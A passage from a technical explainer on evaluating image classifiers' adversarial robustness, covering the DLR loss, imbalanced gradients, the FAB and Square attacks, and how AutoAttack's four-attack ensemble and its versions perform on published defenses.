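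The denominator uses the third-highest logit because the second-highest would make the loss useless. For a correctly classified image, the CW loss is the second-highest logit minus the highest. Dividing it by the gap between the same two logits would give −1 everywhere, with a gradient of zero. With the third-highest logit, the loss lies between −1 and 0 for correctly classified images, and its gradient is

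$$\nabla_x \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{1}{z_y - z_{\pi_3}} \Big( \nabla_x z_{\pi_2} - (1-r)\,\nabla_x z_y - r\,\nabla_x z_{\pi_3} \Big), \qquad r = |\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)|.$$

The attack raises the second-highest logit while lowering a mixture of the correct logit and the third-highest one. This steers the attack toward images whose two highest logits are close together and well above the third, where the classifier's decision is about to change.

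The targeted version replaces the strongest wrong class with a chosen class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x, y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}.$$

With the original denominator, this loss would always be −1 when $t$ was the class with the third-highest logit. Averaging the third- and fourth-highest logits prevents this. AutoAttack uses the targeted loss on nine wrong classes, one at a time.

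The table compares the losses for logits of 10, 8, 5 and 3, where the first class is correct and the second is the target. The two cross-entropy columns give the gradient's weights on the correct and runner-up logits, computed in single precision.

| Logits multiplied by | Cross-entropy, correct logit | Cross-entropy, runner-up | CW | DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.125 | 0.118 | −2 | −0.4 | −1/3 |
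| 10 | 0 | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.4 | −1/3 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −200 | −0.4 | −1/3 |

DLR is $-(10-8)/(10-5) = -0.4$, and targeted DLR is $-(10-8)/(10-4) = -1/3$. After multiplying the logits by 10, the cross-entropy gradient still raises the runner-up logit but no longer lowers the correct one. After multiplying them by 100, the gradient is zero.

### Where invariance does not help

DLR needs at least three classes and targeted DLR at least four. With two classes, no loss that is invariant to both shifting and rescaling the logits has a useful gradient. A shift-invariant loss can depend only on the difference between the two logits, and if it is also scale-invariant, it can depend only on the sign of that difference, so it is constant on each side of the decision boundary. CW and cross-entropy both work with two classes.

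**Probabilities instead of logits.** Some models end with a softmax layer and return probabilities. In the example above, the probabilities are about 0.875, 0.118, 0.006 and 0.001, and DLR computed from them is −0.87 instead of −0.4. If the logits are first multiplied by 100, the probabilities round to 1, 0, 0 and 0, so DLR stays at −1 and its gradient is zero. If rounding has not destroyed the information, taking logarithms of the probabilities recovers the logits up to a constant, which DLR ignores. Removing the softmax layer before the attack is safer.

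DLR is invariant to shifts and positive rescaling, but many other transformations also leave the decision unchanged. A model with four classes, for example, could replace its logits with their ranks, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Every correctly classified image would then have a DLR of −0.5, and the gradient would be zero. An attacker who knew about this step could use the original logits instead, but AutoAttack does not check for such steps.

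Xiao and colleagues proposed a defense that makes the classifier's output jump as the image changes, so gradients are a poor guide to its output even a short distance away. The defended model's accuracy was 39.99% under APGD-CE and 32.34% under APGD-T, but 20.44% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Croce and Hein acknowledge that neither APGD loss is reliable on such discontinuous models.

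### Why AutoAttack keeps the cross-entropy

AutoAttack still includes the untargeted cross-entropy loss because of randomized defenses, which can classify the same image differently from one run to the next. An adversarial example that barely crosses the decision boundary may therefore fail on the next run. Maximizing cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the correct class even after the first wrong answer. Maximizing DLR can stop too early, because the loss is exactly 1 and its gradient is zero once the correct class has fallen to third place.

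In Croce and Hein's tests of randomized defenses, APGD-CE gave a lower robust accuracy than Auto-PGD with untargeted DLR in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. However, six of the nine used three variants of one model at two values of $\varepsilon$, and the researchers attacked only one variant and reused its adversarial examples on the other two. They noted that randomness had little influence on the variant they attacked, so it probably doesn't explain APGD-CE's advantage in those six comparisons. The other three comparisons are a better test of whether randomness explains the advantage, which was 0.6 to 2.8 points in them.

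### CW against DLR

Croce and Hein compared CW and DLR on the same 43 networks they had used to test Auto-PGD. For each network and loss, they took the lowest robust accuracy from any version of PGD or Auto-PGD. CW was never more than 5 points better than DLR, and it was up to 21.6 points worse. That largest gap was on a network by Wang and Zhang, where the lowest robust accuracy was 56.71% with CW and 35.15% with DLR.

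DLR's advantage over CW comes from a small number of networks. With momentum and a step of $\varepsilon/4$, PGD gave a lower robust accuracy with CW than with DLR on 20 of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. DLR gave the lower accuracy on the other five, by 0.6 to 17.1 points. Averaged over all 43 networks, the two losses gave nearly the same robust accuracy in this setting. Avoiding large failures matters more than gaining a fraction of a point on typical networks when a loss has to work on unknown models with fixed settings.

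Targeting reduces the failures further. Across the 49 deterministic networks in the wider evaluation, APGD-T was always less than 12 points behind the best of AutoAttack's four attacks, while APGD-CE was up to 89 points behind. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) criticizes DLR for using only three logits at a time and proposes a margin between probabilities instead.

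### Imbalanced gradients

The five networks on which DLR won come from four defenses: feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible adversarial training and bilateral adversarial training. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) found a common weakness in attacks on all four in *Imbalanced Gradients*. The CW gradient combines a term that raises the strongest wrong logit with a term that lowers the correct one. If the two terms point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger term, even when only the smaller one leads to an adversarial example.

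They illustrate this with a classifier whose input is a single number. The input starts at 0, class 1 is correct, and the attacker may move it by up to 2 in either direction. Moving it to −2 would make class 2 win. At 0, however, the score of class 1 falls to the right faster than the score of class 2 rises to the left, so an attack on the margin goes to +2, where the classifier is still correct.

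Ma and colleagues measured the imbalance in real networks using only the input values on which the two terms disagree. They summed the size of the margin's gradient separately over the values where each term dominates, then divided the larger sum by the smaller. The four defenses had much higher ratios than ordinary adversarial training. PGD succeeded more often against them when it only raised the strongest wrong logit than when it used the whole margin. However, the ratio does not predict how much an attack will overstate robustness, because the imbalance can shrink during the attack.

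The Margin Decomposition attack spends its first 20 steps on one of the margin's two terms, switching terms between restarts, and the next 80 on the full margin. On each of 17 CIFAR-10 networks at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of four untargeted attacks, including Auto-PGD with DLR. The difference was more than 2 points on six of the networks. For sensible adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from 46.32% to 39.91%.

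The clearest evidence for a cause comes from Ma and colleagues, who trained the same kind of network with and without label smoothing, a method that teaches a network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. With adversarial training, label smoothing raised robust accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but slightly lowered it under Margin Decomposition, from 44.70% to 44.54%. Without adversarial training, a network trained with label smoothing kept 10.86% accuracy under PGD and 0% under Margin Decomposition.

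The usual checks for gradient masking miss this problem, as the four defenses showed none of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had published. Restarts were not enough either. On adversarial interpolation, 100 restarts of 400 steps left 70.70% of 1,000 images correctly classified, while Margin Decomposition left 45.07% of the full test set. The problem also affects black-box attacks, because they also depend on the choice of loss. Switching SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's scores, to the two-stage loss raised its success rate on three of the defenses by 11 to 17 points.

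The DLR gradient formula may explain why DLR does better than CW here. On most of these defenses, the term that lowers the correct logit dominates. If the wrong classes have nearly equal logits, $r$ is close to 1 and DLR gives that term little weight.

AutoAttack is much less vulnerable than a single untargeted attack. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that trying different target classes helps to some extent. The targeted version of Margin Decomposition led the targeted version of DLR by at most 1.52 points. They also built an ensemble by replacing two of AutoAttack's four attacks with their own. This ensemble gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 13 of the 17 networks, by at most 0.40 points, and a slightly higher one on two.

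## FAB and Square Attack: one attack seeks the boundary, the other uses no gradients

Both versions of Auto-PGD try to raise a loss within a region of fixed size by following its gradient. AutoAttack's other two attacks are FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which uses gradients to find the classifier's decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

### One iteration of FAB

Croce and Hein introduced FAB in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. The attack starts from an image $x_{\text{orig}}$ that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$. It looks for the smallest perturbation that makes another class score at least as high as $c$ while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.

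For a linear classifier this would be easy, because the boundary between two classes is flat and a formula gives the nearest point on it. A network's boundary is curved, but FAB replaces it with a flat approximation at the current image $x^{(i)}$. For a wrong class $l$, let $h_l(x) = z_l(x) - z_c(x)$, which is negative as long as the correct class is ahead of $l$. With the gradient $w_l = \nabla h_l(x^{(i)})$, the approximate boundary is the set of images $z$ for which

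$$h_l(x^{(i)}) + \langle w_l,\, z - x^{(i)} \rangle = 0.$$

Such a flat surface is a hyperplane. Its distance from $x^{(i)}$ under the l-infinity norm is $|h_l(x^{(i)})|$ divided by the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w_l$. Under the l2 norm, the divisor is the Euclidean length of $w_l$.

One iteration has four steps.

1. Compute the distance to the hyperplane of every wrong class and choose the class $s$ with the nearest one.
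2. Find the point on this hyperplane that is nearest to $x^{(i)}$ and has all its numbers between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the move from $x^{(i)}$ to that point. Do the same for the original image and let $\delta_{\text{orig}}$ be the move from $x_{\text{orig}}$.
3. Mix the two results, going slightly past the hyperplane, and clip every number to the range from 0 to 1:
$$x^{(i+1)} = P_C\Big( (1-\alpha)\,(x^{(i)} + \eta\,\delta) + \alpha\,(x_{\text{orig}} + \eta\,\delta_{\text{orig}}) \Big), \qquad \alpha = \min\left\{ \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|\delta\| + \|\delta_{\text{orig}}\|},\ \alpha_{\max} \right\}.$$
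4. If the classifier mislabels $x^{(i+1)}$, save this image if it is the closest adversarial example so far. Then move a tenth of the way back towards the original, to $0.1\,x_{\text{orig}} + 0.9\,x^{(i+1)}$, and continue from there.

The usual settings are $\alpha_{\max} = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1.05$, so the attack overshoots the hyperplane by 5% of each move. This helps because the real boundary may lie slightly beyond the approximate one.

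The mixing in step 3 keeps the attack close to the original image. DeepFool, an older attack, also approximates the boundary with hyperplanes, but it projects only the current point, so it can drift further from the original than necessary. It also stops at the first misclassified point it finds. FAB gives the projection of the original image a weight of at most a tenth, because the flat approximation is accurate near $x^{(i)}$ and the original may be some distance away. The weight shrinks further as $x^{(i)}$ approaches the boundary.

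### A step with numbers

Suppose an image has only two numbers, with the original at (0.5, 0.5) and the current image at (0.7, 0.4). At the current image, the nearest wrong class scores 0.4 below the correct one, so $h = -0.4$, and the gradient of $h$ is (3, 1). Under the l-infinity norm, the distance to the hyperplane is $0.4 / (3 + 1) = 0.1$, and the smallest change that reaches it is to raise both numbers by 0.1.

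At the original image, the approximation gives $-0.4 + 3 \times (-0.2) + 1 \times 0.1 = -0.9$, so the distance is $0.9 / 4 = 0.225$. The formula for $\alpha$ gives $0.1 / 0.325 \approx 0.31$, which the cap reduces to 0.1.

| Point | First number | Second number | Largest change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Projection of the current image | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
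| Projection of the original | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.225 |
| Next image, after mixing and overshoot | 0.798 | 0.528 | 0.298 |
| After the backward step | 0.768 | 0.525 | 0.268 |

The last row assumes that the classifier mislabels the next image. FAB's new adversarial example is 0.298 from the original, and the next iteration starts at 0.268. By repeating this, FAB follows the boundary while moving closer to the original.

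The projection must also stay within the image range. If the current image were (0.95, 0.4), with the same $h$ and gradient, raising both numbers by 0.1 would take the first above 1. DeepFool would clip it and end at (1, 0.5), where the approximation still gives −0.15, short of the boundary. FAB accounts for the range when it computes the projection. The first number can rise by only 0.05, which contributes 0.15, so the second must rise by 0.25 to supply the rest, and the projection is (1, 0.65). The computation takes about as long as sorting the image's numbers. If no image in the permitted range lies on the hyperplane, FAB goes to the corner of the range closest to the hyperplane.

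After the last iteration, FAB refines its best adversarial example $x_{\text{out}}$ on the line back to the original. There, $h_s$ is positive at one end and negative at the other, so the boundary lies between them. FAB estimates the crossing point as if $h_s$ changed at a constant rate:

$$x_{\text{temp}} = x_{\text{out}} - \frac{h_s(x_{\text{out}})}{h_s(x_{\text{out}}) - h_s(x_{\text{orig}})}\,(x_{\text{out}} - x_{\text{orig}}).$$

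If $h_s$ is 0.1 at the adversarial example and −0.9 at the original, the estimate lies a tenth of the way from the adversarial example to the original. FAB then replaces one of these two endpoints with the estimate, depending on the sign of $h_s$ there, and repeats the calculation, for three times in all.

### Why FAB needs no ε

PGD searches within a region of radius $\varepsilon$, and its result applies only to that radius. FAB instead returns the distance from each image to the closest adversarial example it found. If the distance is 0.025, the classifier is not robust at that image for any $\varepsilon$ of 0.025 or more. A single run therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at every $\varepsilon$. FAB uses $\varepsilon$ only in random restarts, to limit how far from the original image a new run may begin.

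This saves time when someone needs robust accuracy at several values of $\varepsilon$. With 100 restarts each, PGD took 31,900 seconds to test 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at five values of $\varepsilon$, and FAB took 12,093. The FAB paper acknowledges that PGD could go faster by skipping images already broken at a smaller $\varepsilon$. AutoAttack doesn't benefit from the time saved because it tests one $\varepsilon$ at a time. It counts FAB's result as a success if the distance is within $\varepsilon$.

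FAB has no step size to choose, since the distance to the hyperplane determines how far it moves, but it does have other constants. Croce and Hein changed $\alpha_{\max}$ to 0.05 and $\eta$ to 1.3 for their experiments on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes. AutoAttack uses one set of values for every data set, so on larger images FAB may run with settings that its inventors would not have picked by hand.

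### The cost of many classes, and FAB-T

Step 1 needs the gradient of every class's logit with respect to every number in the image. For $K$ classes and $d$ numbers, FAB has to recompute $K \times d$ entries at each iteration. That is 30,720 entries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 150 million for a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image with 1,000 classes.

The targeted version, FAB-T, fixes a wrong class $t$ and always projects onto the hyperplane between $t$ and the correct class $c$. It needs only the gradient of $z_t - z_c$, which takes the same amount of computation regardless of the number of classes. The target only sets the direction of the search, and an image classified as any wrong class counts as a success. AutoAttack runs FAB-T for 100 iterations on each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores at the original image.

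Fixing the target also tends to make the attack stronger. Croce and Hein ran FAB-T once for each of nine targets and ordinary FAB five times, and FAB-T gave the lower robust accuracy on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 networks. Part of this advantage may come from the four additional runs. On MNIST, ordinary FAB was better on eight of nine networks, by up to 2.3 points. AutoAttack still uses FAB-T there because Square Attack is stronger than both.

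### What FAB found in its own tests

The FAB paper compares FAB with PGD on six networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, each at five values of $\varepsilon$, with 100 restarts for both attacks. Average robust accuracy under the l-infinity norm was 45.5% with FAB and 46.1% with PGD. Under the l2 norm, it was 35.6% with FAB and 44.9% with PGD. PGD used the cross-entropy loss in these tests, which does not give its best results.

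One MNIST network accounts for most of the l2 gap. Without it, the averages are 39.6% and 43.0%. Mądry and colleagues had trained this network to withstand l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3, and it appears to mask its gradients when PGD attacks it under other norms. At an l2 limit of 2, PGD left 57.8% of the images correctly classified and FAB left 0.2%. Under the l-infinity norm, PGD was the stronger attack on this network. At $\varepsilon = 0.325$, just above the training limit, PGD left 64.7% of the images correctly classified and FAB left 81.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger on average under both norms, by 0.9 and 1.5 points.

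### Masked gradients that defeat FAB

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant multiplies $h_l$ and $w_l$ by the same factor, so the hyperplanes and distances don't change. FAB therefore behaves identically on the original and the rescaled network. It also avoids the exponentials that make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. On a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 90.2% of the images correctly classified. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, PGD left 12.9% with a step of $\varepsilon/10$ and 2.5% with a step of $\varepsilon/2$. FAB left 0.3% without any rescaling.

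Croce and Hein attribute this resistance to FAB's dependence on the direction of the gradient and not on its length. This explanation holds when the logits and the gradient shrink together. But a defense could flatten the scores around each image without reducing the lead of the correct class. The hyperplane would then be much further away than the real boundary, and FAB would make a long move. The attack might still work, since the move could carry it out of the flat region and the backward steps could bring it back towards the original image, but the approximation would no longer be reliable.

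FAB cannot work if the gradient is exactly zero, as it is for a classifier that rounds the colour values first. It also fails if the scores jump so often that the gradient at one point barely predicts the scores nearby. FAB-T found no adversarial examples against the discontinuous defense by Xiao and colleagues. It also did badly on a network that Chan and colleagues trained with gradient regularization. The network kept 58.13% accuracy against FAB-T, compared with 0.53% against APGD-T.

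FAB is poorly suited to randomized classifiers because it is designed to find adversarial examples on or very close to the decision boundary, where a small random variation in the classifier's output can make the answer correct again. Croce and Hein therefore leave FAB out when they test most randomized defenses. They did run it on a model by Grathwohl and colleagues at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, where it left 66.48% of the images correctly classified, compared with 7.19% for APGD-CE. Randomness has little influence on this model, so some of that gap may have another cause.

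### Square Attack's random search

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2019) treats the classifier as a black box that returns class scores. It uses random search, which keeps a random change to the input only if it reduces the margin, $z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$. This margin is the CW loss with its sign reversed, and the attack succeeds when it falls below zero.

For the l-infinity norm, the attack first divides the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide and randomly adds either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to each colour channel of each stripe. Convolutional networks are unusually sensitive to such stripes, so the stripes are a better starting point than random noise. The attack then repeats the following steps.

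1. Look up the current patch size and place a square of that size at a random position in the image.
2. For each colour channel, draw either $+2\varepsilon$ or $-2\varepsilon$ and add it to every value in the square.
3. Clip each value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Run the classifier on the new image. If the margin is lower than before, keep the image. Otherwise go back to the previous one.

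The factor of 2 in the second step ensures that a patch always ends up at the edge of the permitted range. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and changes measured in units of 1/255, adding 16 turns a change of −8 into +8. It turns a change of +8 into +24, which clipping returns to +8. Every value therefore differs from the original by exactly 8, unless it reaches black or white first, so the search has only two options for each value. The l2 norm limits the total size of the perturbation, so a larger change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere. That version of the attack therefore moves some of the perturbation from one square window to another.

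The patches shrink over time. The parameter $p$ is the share of the image's pixels that a square patch covers, so its side is $\sqrt{p}$ times the image's width, rounded to a whole number. AutoAttack starts with $p = 0.8$ and halves it on a fixed schedule. On CIFAR-10 images, this schedule gives the following patch sizes.

| Queries | Share of pixels | Side of the patch, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
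| 1–10 | 0.8 | 29 |
| 11–50 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 51–200 | 0.2 | 14 |
| 201–1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 0.05 | 7 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 0.025 | 5 |
| 4,001–5,000 | 0.0125 | 4 |

Large patches make a big difference early on, when almost any change might help. Later, a large patch would probably undo more progress than it makes, and only small corrections still lower the margin.

The schedule was designed for 10,000 queries and has two further halvings, at 6,000 and 8,000. AutoAttack stops at 5,000 queries without compressing the schedule, so on CIFAR-10 Square Attack never tries patches smaller than 4 by 4 pixels. Auto-PGD, by contrast, adjusts its checkpoints to the iteration budget.

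### Why squares

A convolutional network starts by sliding small filters over the image. A 3-by-3 filter computes a weighted sum of the nine pixels under it, so its output can change most if all nine change. An attacker who may alter a fixed number of pixels should therefore arrange them so that as many filter positions as possible lie entirely inside the altered area.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a square or the nearest shape to one contains the most complete filter positions. With 36 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square contains 16, a 4 by 9 rectangle 14, a 3 by 12 rectangle 10, and a 2 by 18 rectangle none.

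The proof concerns the largest change that could occur when the attacker doesn't know the filter's weights. It does not show that the change will be large for a particular filter. If a filter's weights add up to zero, as in a typical edge detector, adding the same amount to all nine pixels doesn't change its output, so the patch has an effect only where the filter overlaps its edges.

Experiments support the choice of squares more directly. Against ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the complete attack needed 73 queries per image on average. Replacing the squares with rectangles raised this to 93, and replacing them with the same number of randomly scattered pixels raised it to 339. Giving every value in a square its own random sign raised it to 153, so the uniform colour shift within each square also matters. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average to 91.

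### Query efficiency

When Square Attack appeared, researchers judged black-box attacks mainly by how many queries they needed, since a real attacker might have to pay for each query or attract attention by sending too many. On ImageNet, Square Attack reduced the average number of queries by a factor of 1.8 to 3, depending on the network, compared with the best previous l-infinity attack. Against a VGG-16 network, the median was one query, so the initial stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half of the images that the attack broke.

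These networks had no defense, and the experiments started with $p = 0.05$, or patches of about 50 by 50 pixels on an ImageNet image. AutoAttack starts with patches of about 200 by 200. The query counts therefore explain why the attack became popular, but they don't show how well it performs inside AutoAttack, where the target is usually a network trained for robustness and the number of queries doesn't matter below the limit.

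Random search also works for other threat models. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to perturbations that change only a few pixels but by any amount, and to adversarial patches and frames around the image. In the few-pixel setting, this black-box attack outperformed even the white-box attacks it was compared with on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### What Square Attack can and cannot see through

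Square Attack compares the margins before and after a patch without computing a gradient, so zero or misleading gradients do not affect it. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant scales both margins by the same factor, so the attack still accepts the same patches. On the CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, where APGD-CE barely lowered accuracy, Square Attack lowered it to 47.99%. Discontinuous scores are also less of a problem, because each patch makes a large change to the image and the attack uses only the resulting margin.

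Square Attack still needs scores that show progress before the decision changes. If a model returned only the ranks of its classes, or probabilities in which the correct class had already rounded to 1, most patches would leave the margin unchanged and the attack would reject them. The search would then have no information to guide it, even though adversarial examples might be easy to reach from a well-chosen direction.

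Randomness can also make Square Attack less effective. If the scores vary between runs, a patch may seem to help only by chance, and the attack then compares every later patch with a margin it can't reproduce. Random logit scaling has this effect. For randomized models, Croce and Hein changed the rule so that a patch has to lower the loss on average over 20 runs of the classifier, and cut the search to 1,000 iterations to limit computation. The modified attack was still weak. On a randomized ensemble by Wang and colleagues with 82.39% clean accuracy, it left 78.61% of the images correctly classified, while APGD-CE left 48.81%.

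On networks with useful gradients, Square Attack is clearly weaker than the white-box attacks. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the ten most robust were 7 to just over 10 percentage points more accurate under Square Attack than under APGD-T. Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, had 53.10% accuracy under Square Attack and 44.28% under APGD-T, with FAB-T close behind APGD-T at 44.75%. A gradient gives a direction for all 3,072 numbers in the image, while each Square Attack query shows only whether changing one random patch helped.

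## What combining the four attacks adds

On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, none of the four attacks alone leaves less than 44.28% of the test images correctly classified. AutoAttack reports 44.04%, because it counts an image as broken if at least one attack breaks it. With $B_A$ for the set of images on which attack $A$ produces an error, as before, the reported figure is

$$1 - \frac{|B_{\text{APGD-CE}} \cup B_{\text{APGD-T}} \cup B_{\text{FAB-T}} \cup B_{\text{Square}}|}{n}.$$

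This worst-case rule can never give a higher robust accuracy than the strongest single attack. If the classifier is deterministic, the rule also can't count an image as broken when it isn't, because every success comes with an adversarial example that proves it. Trying more attacks therefore doesn't produce false positives, unlike repeating a statistical test until it succeeds.

Each further attack tends to contribute less, because it can only add images that the other attacks failed to break. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) prove in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* that an attack never adds more images to a large ensemble than to a smaller one contained in it. They use this property in AutoAE, which builds ensembles by automatic search.

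### The standard version

*AutoAttack*, the page that accompanies Croce and Hein's (2020) code, lists the contents of each version. The standard version runs the attacks in the order shown here.

| Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run | Network passes for an image that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 1 | 100 iterations | about 200 |
| APGD-T | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations | about 1,800 |
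| FAB-T | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations | about 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries | about 5,000 |

Each iteration of Auto-PGD takes one forward pass to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The figure for FAB-T follows from pass counts that Melis and colleagues measured.

Each attack runs only on the images that the previous attacks failed to break. The order of the attacks affects the total amount of computation, but not which images at least one attack can break. APGD-CE comes first and needs by far the least computation. Melis and colleagues tested the ensemble on a robust WideResNet-28-10 network with 1,000 images. APGD-CE broke 286 of them, and the whole ensemble broke 322. The nine runs of APGD-T therefore had only the remaining 714 images to attack.

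A robust model therefore takes longer to test than a weak one. The WideResNet needed an average of 6,683 passes per image, while a much weaker network that masks its gradients needed 1,818. Test time also depends on the size of the network. The vision transformer XCiT-L12 and a small ResNet needed almost the same number of passes, but the test took 6,046 seconds on the transformer and 548 on the ResNet.

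Running the attacks in sequence also doesn't show how strong the later ones are, because they run only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The code has a separate mode that runs every attack on every image.

### Why the targeted versions

Before August 2020, AutoAttack used untargeted versions of FAB and of Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, so results from its first months come from a different ensemble. Croce and Hein switched to the targeted versions to handle data sets with many classes and to make the evaluation faster and more accurate.

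Untargeted Auto-PGD with DLR ran with five restarts and APGD-T with nine targets, as in the comparison of FAB with FAB-T. Outside MNIST, APGD-T gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted attack on 35 of 36 networks, a slightly more consistent lead than FAB-T had over FAB (29 of 32). The largest gap was on the network with sensible adversarial training, where robust accuracy was 48.41% under untargeted Auto-PGD and 35.93% under APGD-T. Here too, the targeted attack's larger budget, 900 iterations instead of 500, may explain some of its advantage.

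On MNIST, untargeted Auto-PGD was stronger than the targeted version on six of nine networks, by up to 1.4 points. Square Attack makes up for the difference, as it does with FAB.

Nine targets cover all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 9 of 999 on ImageNet. On the latter two data sets, AutoAttack relies on the easiest wrong class to reach being among the nine with the highest scores on the original image.

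### The plus and rand versions

The "plus" version leaves targeted Auto-PGD, targeted FAB and Square Attack unchanged. It runs APGD-CE with five restarts and adds untargeted Auto-PGD with DLR and untargeted FAB, also with five restarts each. At 100 iterations per run, the gradient-based attacks take up to 3,300 iterations per image, compared with 1,900 in the standard version. Untargeted FAB makes the plus version impractical for data sets with many classes.

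The "rand" version is for randomized classifiers. It uses expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over repeated passes. If $f_r$ is the classifier with random draw $r$, each step follows

$$g = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\big(f_{r_j}(x),\, y\big), \qquad m = 20.$$

The name refers to random transformations of the image, such as small rotations, but the method works for any source of randomness. Suppose raising one colour value increases the loss in 60% of the draws and decreases it by the same amount in the rest. A single draw gives the wrong sign 40% of the time, while the average of 20 draws does so about 13% of the time.

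Averaging makes each step take 20 times as much computation, so the rand version runs only untargeted Auto-PGD, once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the DLR loss. It leaves out Square Attack and FAB, which is unsuited to randomized models.

Randomness in the classifier also undermines the worst-case rule, because a single wrong answer is then only weak evidence that an attack works. Suppose two attacks each produce an image that the classifier mislabels in 30% of runs. If AutoAttack tests each image once, the chance of at least one error is 51%, which is higher than the error rate for either image. In their 2020 experiments, Croce and Hein avoided this by running the classifier five times on each attack's result and keeping the result it mislabelled most often.

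Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who present a modified version called *AutoAttackFix*, argue that AutoAttack underperforms on randomized models because the released code judges success from a single evaluation. Running the attacks in sequence probably contributes, because an image that one attack breaks by luck never reaches the next attack, which might have found a perturbation that works more often.

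### Insurance against the failure of one attack

Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining different attacks. One is that any single attack can fail on an entire model. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, for six of the 49 deterministic networks in their 2020 evaluation.

| Network | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang et al., without adversarial training | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
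| Chan et al. | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao et al. | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Mądry et al., MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Carmon et al. | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |

Testing only with APGD-CE would have made the network by Pang and colleagues look extremely robust, although an adversarial example exists for every test image. Testing only with FAB-T would have similarly overestimated the robustness of the networks by Chan and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues.

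The largest gap to the best attack on the same network was under 12 points for APGD-T and 89 for APGD-CE. Croce and Hein report 59 points for FAB-T and 70 for Square Attack, but the Square Attack figure is too low. On another network by Pang and colleagues, tested at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ in the paper's appendix, Square Attack left 88.55% of the images correctly classified and APGD-T left 0.01%, a gap of more than 88 points.

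APGD-T is the most reliable attack by this measure, and it also gave the lowest robust accuracy of the four most often, on 33 of the 49 networks. Square Attack was best on nine, eight of them for MNIST, and FAB-T on five. On the other two networks, APGD-T tied for first with another attack. APGD-CE was never the best, so its main benefit in the standard version is removing easy images with little compute.

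Combining four attacks gives less protection against missed weaknesses than the number suggests, because three of them follow gradients and a defense that makes gradients useless can weaken all three. That leaves only Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. The reported gaps also compare each attack with the best of the four, so they can't show when all four do badly on a network.

### Different images on the same model

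The other reason for combining attacks is that two of them may reach similar robust accuracies on the same network by breaking different images. The network by Wang and Zhang in the table is the clearest case. FAB-T, the best single attack, left 2,910 of the 10,000 test images correctly classified, and the ensemble left 2,693, so the other three attacks broke 217 images that FAB-T missed. APGD-T missed 280 images that at least one of the others broke.

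On the network by Carmon and colleagues, the ensemble improved on APGD-T by one image, or 0.01 points. Most gains are similarly small. Across the 49 networks, the median gain over the best single attack is 0.02 points, and on 33 of them the gain is at most 0.1 points.

The gain exceeds one point on only five networks. Four of these use adversarial interpolation, sensible adversarial training or bilateral adversarial training, three of the four defenses in which Ma and colleagues found imbalanced gradients. The fifth uses the discontinuous defense by Xiao and colleagues. This is probably because competent attacks all find the same vulnerable images on an ordinary adversarially trained network, but each fails on different images when the loss is distorted.

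If so, a large gain suggests that the reported robust accuracy may still be too high, because when the four attacks break different images, a fifth may well break more. On the defenses with imbalanced gradients, however, AutoAttack seems to have missed little, since Ma and colleagues' own ensemble gained at most 0.40 points over it.

### Are all four needed?

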